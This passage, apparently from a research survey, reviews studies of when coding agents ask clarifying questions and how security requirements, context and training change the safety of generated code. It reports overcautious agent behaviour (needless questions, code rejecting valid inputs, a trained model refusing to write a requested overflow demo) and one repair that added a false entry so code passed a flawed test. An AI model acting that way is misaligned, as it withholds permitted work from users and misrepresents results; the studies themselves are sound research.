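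The training improved the model's questions more than its ability to judge when people would find a request unclear. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% to 61% of the time and scored between 24.3 and 29.1. The version built on Llama 2 agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from random choice. It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

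*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to programming, writing and mathematics. For programming, GPT-4o-mini played a user who wanted help with one of 600 coding problems. To score a reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns of the conversation. The score went up if the final code worked and if another model rated the conversation as engaging, and it went down as the conversation got longer.

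In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. The original model's guess scored higher for helpfulness when the two replies were rated alone, but the trained model's questions scored higher when the rating included the simulated future.

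Training raised the share of coding conversations that ended in working code from 9.3% to as much as 14.0%. Instructing the original model to ask raised the share to 11.0%. The instructed model sometimes asked when it didn't need to, and one person who used it for writing complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The length penalty in CollabLLM didn't prevent needless questions either. Wu and colleagues tested a coding-trained version on questions about short passages, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, people still finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original and were 17.6% more satisfied, although one complained of having to repeat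 information.

### Making needless questions costly

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built a coding assistant from separate parts, with no penalty for needless questions. A small classifier decides whether a request is clear enough. If it isn't, a second model writes clarifying questions, and the classifier checks the request again together with the user's reply. This repeats until the request is clear or the assistant reaches a limit. An ordinary coding model then writes the code.

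GPT-4o-mini generated the training data, which were 4,161 requests labelled for clarity on a four-point scale and 9,969 requests paired with clarifying questions. The classifier was right 73% of the time. Ten undergraduate research assistants compared the assistant's answers with those of a model that had seen only the vague request. They judged the assistant's answers more correct in 66% of 50 cases and no less correct in the rest. Much of this advantage could come from the extra information in the users' replies, which the other model did not receive. A language model also wrote those replies.

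Darji and Lutellier call needless questions "low-cost" because they don't make the final answer much worse. However, their system took an average of 133 seconds per request to write questions on a free cloud computer. Faster hardware would shorten that wait, but the user would still have to read the questions and reply.

The paper also suggests that clarifying questions might lead to more secure code, but leaves testing this to further research. Its example of a security-related question, "What should happen if the API call fails?", is mainly about error handling.

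Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made the user's effort part of the score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts with the highest scores. The main task was to find which functions in a project needed changing to fix a reported bug. A simulated user had the full report, and the agent usually saw only a vague version. The agent's score included these amounts for questions:

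| The agent's questions | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The full report answers every question | +0.05 in total |
| The user can only say "I don't know" | −0.1 for each question |
| The user must read code or documentation to answer | −0.5 for each question |

The agent could also gain up to 1 point for finding the right functions, and it gained or lost points depending on whether it followed the user's preferences, such as asking only at the start. A question the user couldn't answer lost the agent as much as a tenth of the points for the task.

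Before training, the agent asked questions on half of the vague requests. After training, it did so on all of them, and it still rarely asked about precise ones. The number of questions the user couldn't answer rose early in training and then fell. An agent trained without the effort penalty asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or had to research. It was also slightly worse at finding the right functions, scoring 53.4, compared with 56.3 for the agent trained with the penalty.

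Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. They rated it above the model it was trained from and about level with GPT-5. But it asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer than either model did. The simulated users had almost never reported such questions. Participants complained of generic or excessive questions and said the agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

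The developer may not know how others will use a function either. An agent then has to accept "I don't know" and choose a version of the code, and rewarding it for getting answers doesn't teach it which version to choose.

### Rewards for finding the missing fact

Other training methods reward the agent for asking about specific facts that the researchers have removed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed three to five facts from each database or software task, and the agent discovered most of the gaps only as it worked. They trained the model Qwen3 32B to ask about the missing facts. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found.

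The points for individual questions imply a threshold like Horvitz's. If *q* is the probability that a question will find a hidden fact, its expected score is 0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 25%. The reward at the end makes less promising questions worthwhile too. Trinh and colleagues chose unequal amounts to encourage the model to try questions.

With 120 training tasks in each field, the model learned to ask more relevant questions, find more of the missing facts and complete more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice when it can't resolve something alone. The tests used only 30 tasks per field, so the evidence is limited, but it gives some reason to hope that such training would also help with questions about security.

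In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts are worth asking about. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how often an agent still fixed the bug. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% overall. Success was most closely associated with details of the error, such as the message a program prints when it crashes. Software versions and settings were missing from only 3% of a sample of poorly specified reports, but their absence seemed to matter a good deal. The researchers treat their ranking of the kinds of information as a rough guide because the estimates were uncertain.

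They then trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. It learned first from 3,000 examples, and then from reinforcement learning on 1,000 more bug reports. Four equally weighted scores made up the reward:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered.
- **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't generic or repetitive.
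- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the full report can answer.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested.

The scores applied in that order, and a set of questions that did too badly on one received nothing for that score or any later one. This prevented the model from earning points for answerability by asking for facts it already had.

On 250 vague reports, the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs when CLARITI asked the questions and 35.6% when GPT-5 did, a difference of three bugs. But CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. The agent fixed 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full reports.

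Without answerability in the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Even when CLARITI was fully trained, the full report could answer only 37% of its questions. In one case CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't have answered.

A model can also be made to ask without training. ClarifyGPT, for example, writes several programs for the same request and asks a question if they behave differently, although according to *CONTRA* it asks many unnecessary questions. Both ClarifyGPT and CONTRA's own method would be poor ways to find the question about the random ID.

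The rewards in these coding studies would do little to encourage that question either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues derived the importance of each kind of information from tests of whether the repaired program worked, so a fact that affects only security would have almost no weight. In HiL-Bench, a model would lose 0.1 points for asking "Will this value protect an account?" unless the researchers had hidden the answer. Both methods could account for security if someone added tasks where the answer determines which code is safe. Otherwise, the penalties could teach a model to avoid a question that would have prevented an attack.

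### Why Claude Code stops, and why users interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often an agent asks in everyday use. To find out why Claude Code stops and why users interrupt it, Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. These were the most common reasons Claude stopped:

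| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A question about the random ID could count as clarifying the request ("Will this ID protect an account?") or as offering a choice ("Do you want the faster generator or the secure one?"). Anthropic doesn't report how many of Claude's questions concerned security.

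Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give a rough idea of what it failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably fixing ordinary mistakes, but others had information that Claude could have requested. In another 17%, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users wanted to change the requirements in only 5% of interruptions.

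Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic's article gives no exact rates in its text. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the results. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude discusses a plan before it edits anything. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but the study can't show how much of the increase comes from that training.

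Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. Complexity is also a poor guide to danger. A compiler is complex but may run only on its author's computer, whereas the function that makes a reset link is one line long. An agent that asks mainly about complex tasks could easily fail to ask about the random ID.

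### Automatic approval and unattended work

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Users can turn on automatic approval instead. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* says that with automatic approval, the agent takes many steps without asking permission but still asks for clarification as needed. When approval is required, a request to edit a file shows the user the proposed code, and a careful user might notice `random.choice` in a function for reset links and stop the edit. When edits go through automatically, a clarifying question may be the only thing that prompts the user to think about the random number generator before the code is in place.

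Experienced users still supervise Claude. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This works well for visible problems, such as a program that crashes or an agent that edits the wrong file. But a predictable ID looks like any other ID, so the user sees no reason to step in.

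Most of these users are still close enough to answer a question, since half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Someone who has left the agent alone for that long may be away when it asks a question.

Anthropic's figures on questions come only from interactive sessions, where a person can reply. They don't cover scripts that start Claude Code and collect the result, or jobs that run overnight. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes modes in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that keep the agent working until it meets a set condition. If the condition is that all functional tests pass, either version of the random ID will meet it, and the agent has no reason to stop and ask.

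A question in such a run can delay the work until morning. Researchers have also found that waiting for an answer can expose an agent to instructions planted by an attacker. In Horvitz's terms, asking is worth much less when nobody is there to answer, and the agent has to choose between the remaining options. In the parser example, it should write the strict version if the chance that the data controls permissions is above 37.5%. It can still record the question for the user to answer later, as long as someone reads it before the code goes into use.

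## Code written with and without stated security requirements

An agent working overnight can't ask anyone questions, but someone can tell it beforehand which attacks the code must withstand. Researchers have compared code that models wrote with and without this information. The comparison gives an idea of how often models leave out a protection because nobody mentioned it, and how often they can't build it.

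### Failures of specification and of capability

Suppose a model uses `random.choice` in a password-reset link. A researcher can add "Nobody must be able to predict this value" to the request and run it again. If the model now uses `secrets.choice`, it was already able to write the secure version, and the first result was a specification failure. If it still uses `random.choice`, or writes its own generator that isn't secure, the failure is one of capability. The insecure code can look the same in both cases, so the researcher can't determine the cause just by reading it.

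*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, published by Pedro Farinha in October 2026, applies this idea to two sets of programming tasks, DualGauge and BaxBench. Both normally give a model a task without security requirements, then run security tests the model hasn't seen. Farinha argues that a low score partly reflects missing information, because the model has to guess which protections the tests will check for.

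The requirements came from a security manual that Farinha had written. A search tool matched the words of each task to parts of the manual and returned a list of requirements, such as "general validation of external input". The list contained no code, and the tool had no access to the tests. The model did each task once with its list and once without it.

### Farinha's results on DualGauge and BaxBench

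DualGauge consists of short tasks, each asking for a function or a small program. The benchmark runs the code, and GPT-4o judges most of the results. Farinha picked 59 of its 177 Python tasks at random and gave them to Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7:

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every security test | 26 tasks (44.1%) | 46 tasks (78.0%) |
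| Passed every functional test | 25 tasks (42.4%) | 20 tasks (33.9%) |
| Passed both | 12 tasks (20.3%) | 18 tasks (30.5%) |

Without the requirements, the code for 33 tasks failed at least one security test. With them, the code for 23 of those tasks passed every test, so about 70% of the insecure programs look like specification failures. Some might have passed on a second attempt anyway, but only three tasks went from passing every test to failing at least one. The gains were large for some kinds of attack, such as log injection, in which an attacker's text adds false lines to a program's records. The code passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them.

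Before the experiment, Farinha chose as the main measure the number of tasks for which the code passed both kinds of test. That number rose from 12 to 18, with eight tasks improving and two getting worse. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

BaxBench tests models on writing the whole server side of a web application, first with functional tests and then with attacks. Farinha used BaxBench's 28 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.5 and one Python framework, FastAPI. In this study, a separate agent looked up the security requirements, left out those that didn't apply, and added the rest to the request.

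BaxBench also includes a prompt for each scenario that warns the model about the exact weaknesses the tests check for. BaxBench calls this prompt unrealistic, because developers rarely know the weaknesses in advance, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting can achieve.

| Information in the request | Working programs (of 28) | Working, and no attack succeeded | Secure share of working programs |
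|---|---|---|---|
| No security requirements | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Farinha's requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| The weaknesses the tests look for | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The rise from 65% to 86% overstates the improvement, because only one more program was both working and secure. The number of working programs that an attack could break fell from nine to three, but the number of programs that failed the functional tests rose from two to seven. In two further runs, in which Claude Code wrote the applications using Claude Opus 4.7, the secure share of working programs also rose, from 70% to 83% with the FastAPI framework and from 75% to 84% with Flask. But the number of programs that were both working and secure fell by one with FastAPI and by two with Flask.

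BaxBench also publishes results for all 392 of its tasks, which combine the 28 scenarios with 14 programming environments. On the leaderboard as of 4 October 2026, which Farinha cites, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote working, secure code for 56.1% of tasks without a reminder, 66.1% with a general request to follow security best practices, and 68.6% with the list of weaknesses. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, fell from 86.2% without a reminder to 84.7% with the general request and 80.9% with the list. In early 2025, the best model on BaxBench, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of tasks.

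The BaxBench leaderboard does not seem to include scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on BaxBench's successor, AutoBaxBench, and on other benchmarks.

### Strict code that failed functional tests

In the BaxBench run with Claude Opus 4.5, six programs failed the functional tests with the requirements but passed without them. Two contained ordinary mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. According to Farinha, the other four were stricter than the task required:

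- One refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character application secret.
- One demanded passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type, the label that tells a server what kind of data it is receiving.
- One rejected a request with an unknown field.

The unknown field appeared in a login test. According to the specification, a login request has two fields, an email address and a password, but the test sent the user's whole record, which also contained a name. The strict program treated the extra field as an error and refused the login.

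This is a small instance of the old disagreement about the robustness principle, and neither the task nor the specification shows which behaviour the developer wants. The same difficulty arises with a minimum password length, which makes sense on a public website but could be a nuisance in a demonstration that runs on one laptop.

A DualGauge task asked for a function that returns the *n*-th Fibonacci number. With the security requirements stated, the model wrote a function that rejected any *n* above 100,000, a limit the model chose itself. Without them, the function accepted an *n* of 10¹⁵ and ran until the benchmark stopped it after 60 seconds. GPT-4o passed both versions. The limit protects a public server from a visitor who asks for an enormous calculation, but it makes the function useless to a mathematician who wants the millionth term.

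The code for 23 DualGauge tasks became secure, but for 17 of them it failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test didn't allow for, four to tests that required a detail missing from the task, four to code that didn't run the way the test needed, and two to mistakes by the model. *AppSec Core* (2026), a later account of the experiment, uses the seven tasks as evidence that benchmarks can penalise security controls.

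Farinha also reran the functional tests on the BaxBench programs that Claude Code had written, using values that followed published standards. The passwords and the application secret were longer, and the card numbers passed the usual validity check. Among programs written with the security requirements, the number that were working and secure rose from 16 to 20 for FastAPI and from 17 to 19 for Flask. Among those written without the requirements, it stayed at 17 for FastAPI and 19 for Flask. Farinha chose the new values after seeing which tests had failed, so this is weak evidence that the requirements help overall, but it does show that much of the apparent loss depended on a few values in the tests.

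### Limits of the experiment

Farinha designed the manual and the search tool, and no outside experts have reviewed the manual's content. Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task. Farinha alone decided why programs had failed, and 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks had already appeared in trial runs that helped settle the instructions. GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. On two tasks it marked every security test as passed although the code hadn't run.

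The experiment also doesn't test whether anyone could have worked out from the request that a protection was necessary, and this limit matters more for code with an unseen context. Farinha's manual has three sets of requirements, for applications of low, medium and high risk. An organisation is supposed to choose a set based on who can reach the application, how sensitive its data is, and how much damage a failure would do. The benchmarks don't provide this information, so Farinha assumed medium risk for every task. The experiment is still good evidence that a model often builds a protection once someone asks for it.

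### Supplying the context, or just asking for security

A study from July 2026 comes closer to this question because some of its prompts supply missing facts about where the code will run. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, wrote 2,700 test cases in nine programming languages. Half were ordinary requests with a risk of insecure code, and each had a partner with added security guidance. The cases covered three scenarios:

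| Scenario | Example | What the added guidance contained |
|---|---|---|
| Vague requirements | "Implement a login API" | General security advice |
| Missing operating context | "Implement a file upload service", without saying whether it is public | Assumptions about where the code runs, and security limits |
| Conflict between security and function | A request to switch off the check of a website's identity | A reworded request that is compatible with good practice |

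Without the guidance, each of the eight models wrote vulnerable code in more than 56% of cases. Of the three scenarios, vague requirements had the highest rate, at 66%, while conflicts had a rate of 52%. The scenarios had equal numbers of cases, so the rate for missing operating context must be between about 50% and 66%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

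With the guidance, the vulnerability rate fell by between 37% (Qwen3-4B) and 45% (Claude Sonnet 4). But in the scenario with conflicts, up to 19% of the outputs changed from secure to vulnerable, and the net improvement dropped to 12 percentage points.

Variation in the models' answers could explain most of these regressions, so they may not mean that the guidance did harm. The models answered each prompt five times, with settings that make answers vary. If both figures describe the conflict scenario as a whole, 48% of the original outputs were secure and 40% of the new ones were vulnerable. If the original and new outputs were unrelated, about 19% of pairs (0.48 × 0.40) would change from secure to vulnerable.

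Ma and colleagues used static analysers to look for vulnerabilities, and experts made the final decision with help from GPT-5. An expert who labels an upload service vulnerable because anyone can use it must assume that strangers can reach it. For the original prompts, the expert knew no more than the model did about whether they could.

Security advice had much less effect in a test of cryptographic code. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, wrote three versions of each of 150 Python tasks. The neutral version asked for production-ready code without mentioning security, the secure version demanded specific good practices, and the insecure version encouraged a bad shortcut. GPT-4o then looked for 58 types of flaw. These are the shares of programs with at least one:

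| Model | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 74.2% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | 65.3% |

CIPHER's secure prompts lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 points, compared with the 34-point gain in Farinha's DualGauge experiment. Each secure prompt named a few practices, which the model often followed, but any other flaw still counted against the program. Farinha's requirement lists were broad, and DualGauge ran only about six security tests per task. Requirements help a model more when they cover most of what the tests will check.

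The absolute rates in CIPHER are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o judged the code and agreed with experts on only about 86% of the 210 verdicts that Manolov and colleagues checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model from an earlier generation that had flaws in 56.0% of its programs. The stronger model may have written more elaborate code, which would have given GPT-4o more to flag.

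### What a one-sentence reminder leaves out

Newer models respond more strongly to a simple reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the code should do without mentioning security. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models, writing code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7%, although about 89% of its programs worked.

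The researchers then added one sentence asking for an implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16 to 17 points for two other models, but by only about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of the original failures were therefore specification failures in a loose sense, because the models could avoid them once the prompt mentioned security.

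The reminder didn't help with every kind of flaw. Without it, the six models together wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. A careful programmer prevents these errors in almost any program. The rate was 2.4% when the risk was a server fetching data from any address a visitor names, and 0.7% when it was a response revealing too much. With the reminder, these two rates were still among the lowest.

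Wu and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge each defence requires. Preventing a memory error requires a check in the code itself, while preventing the other two requires a policy on which addresses the server may contact or which data a user may see. The task never states that policy. A reminder to be secure changes the model's priorities, but the model still doesn't know, for example, whether a customer's phone number is public.

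One task was to write a Java service that imports archives and reads each file in them as YAML, which involves the same choice between loaders as in PyYAML. Kimi K3 used the default loader, which can build any object the file names. It also wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug in how the service handled damaged archives. Its service passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader and passed all the tests.

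The reminder had little effect on the share of working programs, which fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by 2.5 points for Qwen3.8-Max. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues accepted a set of functional tests only if both the vulnerable program and the repaired one passed it, which excluded any test that depended on the flaw. A similar check on BaxBench's login scenario would have caught `pass1` only if the repaired program had enforced a minimum password length.

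### Defences that reject valid input

Strictness can also break behaviour that a task explicitly requires. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript function that stores values from users in the header of a web response. The header is a list of settings, one per line, so an attacker can add a setting of their choice by including a line break in a value.

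One of the headers states which languages a reader prefers. The value `en-US, en;q=0.9` means American English first and any other English second. The researchers tried several ways of prompting the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, with five attempts each:

- With the task alone, it stored every value unchecked, so the attack always worked.
- With descriptions of weaknesses that might apply, it blocked line breaks but usually accepted only a single language tag such as `en-US`. Four of the five programs rejected valid lists like the one above.
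- With the researchers' own method, four of the five programs rejected line breaks and accepted everything else the task allowed.

Here the task listed `en-US, en;q=0.9` as a valid value, so not seeing the context doesn't excuse the mistake. In a less clear case, the task was to write a function that lists a folder's contents, with `/tmp/reports` as a valid input. A different model, prompted with examples of secure code, wrote a function that rejected every path starting from the top of the disk. Such a limit can be wise if strangers choose the folder, but the task didn't require one, and it blocked the task's own example.

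Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. Asking for code that was both functional and secure, instead of asking the model to check only that the code worked, raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%. But it lowered the share of working programs from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that were both secure and working rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

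Their method, SecGent, reached 93.3% with the same model. It looks up security weaknesses relevant to the task, then writes one functional test and one security test before it writes any code. It runs the code against both tests and keeps a repair only if one result improves and the other doesn't get worse. The repairs helped mostly by restoring lost functionality. Across all five models in the study, 71 repairs made a failing program both working and secure, and 66 of those programs had not worked before. A model can therefore be cautious without losing much functionality if it also checks what the code must still accept.

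The method fails when the tests are wrong, and 11 repairs made a good program worse. In one case, the model had written a test that expected a folder's own name to appear in the list of its contents. The correct program failed this test, so the model added a false entry to the list. In two others, the repaired code rejected every header value with a space in it. The functional test did not detect this because it used only `en-US`, which has no space.

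### When reading more of the project helps

Some of the missing policies are written down elsewhere in the project. *A.S.E 2.0* tested whether models write more secure code when they see more of it. The researchers took 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and removed the code where each vulnerability had been. Six models then rewrote that code from a description that didn't mention the danger. All of them saw the file with the gap, and the researchers varied what else they saw:

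| Additional material | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| About 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of code selected by Claude Code | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| About 118,000 tokens from the project | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Only the relevant protections and the path of the attacker's data | 62.3% | 24.8% |

When models read a large part of the project, their code worked more often but was no more secure. The material in the last row had fewer than 3,000 tokens and nearly doubled the share of secure code. Experts chose those passages by hand, so the result shows how much the right material can help, but not what a model would find on its own.

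Large amounts of code contain insecure examples as well as protections. When the researchers inserted one insecure example next to the relevant protection, the share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. Removing one of the protections lowered the share of secure programs by 3.9 to 8.1 points.

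The security of a model's code can depend heavily on which files the model sees. The image library libjpeg-turbo had a GIF reader that crashed on images with a width of zero, while its readers for other formats rejected such images. When GPT-5.4 saw the check in one of those other readers, it copied the check, and its code was secure in every run. When it saw any of four other selections of code that lacked the check, its code was never secure.

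The other case is OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The correct permission appeared in a single file, and similar pages had no check. None of the 18 programs written without that file were secure. General security advice didn't solve the problem either. Some programs checked only that the user had logged in, which left the flaw in place, and others required administrator rights, which locked out the doctors. When the models were shown the permission, 12 of 18 programs were secure, and four checked it only after changing the record.

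The doctors' case shows that conservative defaults can fail for permissions. The strictest rule for a patient's record is wrong, unlike the cautious generator for a random ID, and no version of the code is right without the policy.

Coding agents can search for such a policy, but they seldom do. *A.S.E 2.0* reports that 9% of agents' searches mentioned a security concept, and that agents saw the relevant protection in 27% to 36% of runs. In 41% of the runs where agents saw the protection, they didn't use it. Agents produced secure code in 34.5% of the runs where they found and used the protection, and in 12.7% of the runs where they never saw it.

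The experts judged that a model could infer the necessary protection from the request and the open file in 38 of the tasks. In 99, it needed other code from the project, and in eight, neither was enough. Cases like those eight were rare among these tasks, but the researchers started from known vulnerabilities in finished projects, where the dangerous use already existed. They may be more common with new library functions, which have no callers yet for a model to read.

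### Copying the code next door

Newer models also write secure code less often when similar code in the project is insecure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents two versions of the same 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average gap across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

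The same models wrote the secure version when the examples used it, so these failures were not mainly due to a lack of capability. Lack of knowledge explains only some of them, since the agents found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time when the researchers asked them to look for bugs in their own insecure code. The agents pointed to similar code in the project in 76.5% of cases when asked why they had written the code that way.

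The effect was smaller on web applications from AutoBaxBench, where the neighbouring programs had nothing to do with the task. Insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share of working, secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The agents copied more when told to follow the project's style. When warned not to bring in bugs from existing code, they copied less insecure code than they did under the style instruction, but they also benefited less from good examples.

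An agent that reads a project learns what its developers usually do, which may differ from what the new code needs. If a project uses `random` for chart labels in ten places, an agent may use it again for a value that goes into a reset link.

### A test's author has to assume a use

Each benchmark in these studies needs a definition of correct behaviour. Security tests, such as one that tries to predict the next random ID, are written for uses where insecure code is dangerous. Functional tests are often written as if the use were more tolerant, because test writers choose convenient inputs. BaxBench's tests attack an application's login system as if strangers could reach it, but they also register a user on the same application with the password `pass1`.

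A program has to satisfy both assumptions to score well on the combined measure. The test's author has therefore already decided how the code will be used, and the model has to guess that decision. It can lose points if its code rejects an input that a real developer would also want to reject, or if the code has a weakness that nobody could exploit in the user's intended program.

The score also leaves out protections that the tests don't check. In the BaxBench run with Claude Opus 4.5, Farinha found limits on the number of requests in 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements, and in none of those written without them. The model also switched off the pages that document an application's interface in 21 of the programs written with the requirements, and in none of the others. Switching them off hides information from attackers on a public server but mainly inconveniences colleagues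 on an internal tool, and the score is the same in either case.

CIPHER's rules make little allowance for uncertainty about how code will be used. If a program omits a step that matters for security, the judge counts a flaw unless the prompt assigns that step to other code. The judge must also ignore comments, so a model gets no credit for stating that a function is unsuitable for secrets. Yet one of the 58 flaws is code that may use up a system's supply of randomness or wait for more, which is the problem Liquibase had after Apache Commons chose the more cautious generator.

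Running an attack gives firmer evidence of a weakness than reading the code. In *A.S.E 2.0*, static analysis and real attacks disagreed about 36.8% of working programs. The analysers missed 40% of the programs that an attack broke and flagged 27% of those that withstood it. But while a successful attack proves that the weakness exists, it can't show that anyone outside the test would be in a position to use it.

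Farinha proposes measuring the share of applicable requirements a program meets, alongside the attacks it resists. This would give credit for the limits on requests, and listing each requirement would make the assumptions visible. But someone would still have to decide which requirements apply, and that depends on the deployment context.

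## Training safer defaults, and what models learn from insecure code

Users seldom state security requirements, so some researchers have trained models to write secure code by default. A model trained this way can become too cautious and add protections where they do harm.

### GoodVibe changes a small part of the model

Thang, Wu and colleagues (*GoodVibe*, 2026) tried to make models safer in "vibe coding", in which people ask for programs quickly and informally and rarely mention security. They suspected that the models already had the ability to write secure code but didn't use it, in which case a small change might be enough.

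A language model is built in layers, and each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GoodVibe finds the neurons that most affect the model's judgement of security and trains only those:

1. The model reads pieces of code and labels each one secure or insecure.
2. For each neuron, the researchers calculate how strongly a small change in its parameters would affect the model's error on this task.
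3. They select the 50 neurons with the highest scores in each layer and group similar ones, so that each group changes together.
4. They train the selected neurons on examples of secure code and leave the rest of the model as it was.

The score in the second step is an average over all the examples:

score of neuron *i* = average of |∂*L* / ∂*θᵢ*|

Here *L* is the model's error and *θᵢ* are the neuron's parameters. Training randomly chosen neurons instead gave much worse results.

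The data came from a public collection of 4,656 pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, written for the same request. Thang and colleagues trained six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on requests they had held back. These are the average shares of programs that a judge considered secure:

| Method | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| No training, but told to "write code in a secure manner" | 51.6% | 75.0% |
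| GoodVibe | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| Training every parameter | 86.3% | 83.0% |

GoodVibe adjusted an average of 1.9 million parameters per model, compared with 9 billion for full training. For Java, a short instruction worked almost as well as GoodVibe, so many of the Java failures were specification failures. The instruction was much less effective for C++.

The judge was a small language model that read the code without running it. When GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead, the C++ average still rose substantially, from 46.1% to 75.5%, but the Java average rose only from 66.7% to 71.5%.

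The training did little damage to the models' other abilities. Their scores on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and programming fell by an average of 1.03%, although two of the Qwen3 models lost more than that on programming.

None of these tests would reveal needless caution, and one of the paper's examples suggests why that matters. The request is for a C++ program that copies a long string "that will cause a buffer overflow", which means writing past the end of the memory reserved for it. The trained model added size checks to prevent the overflow, which Thang and colleagues present as an improvement. But a teacher who wanted to demonstrate an overflow would have received a program that doesn't do what they asked.

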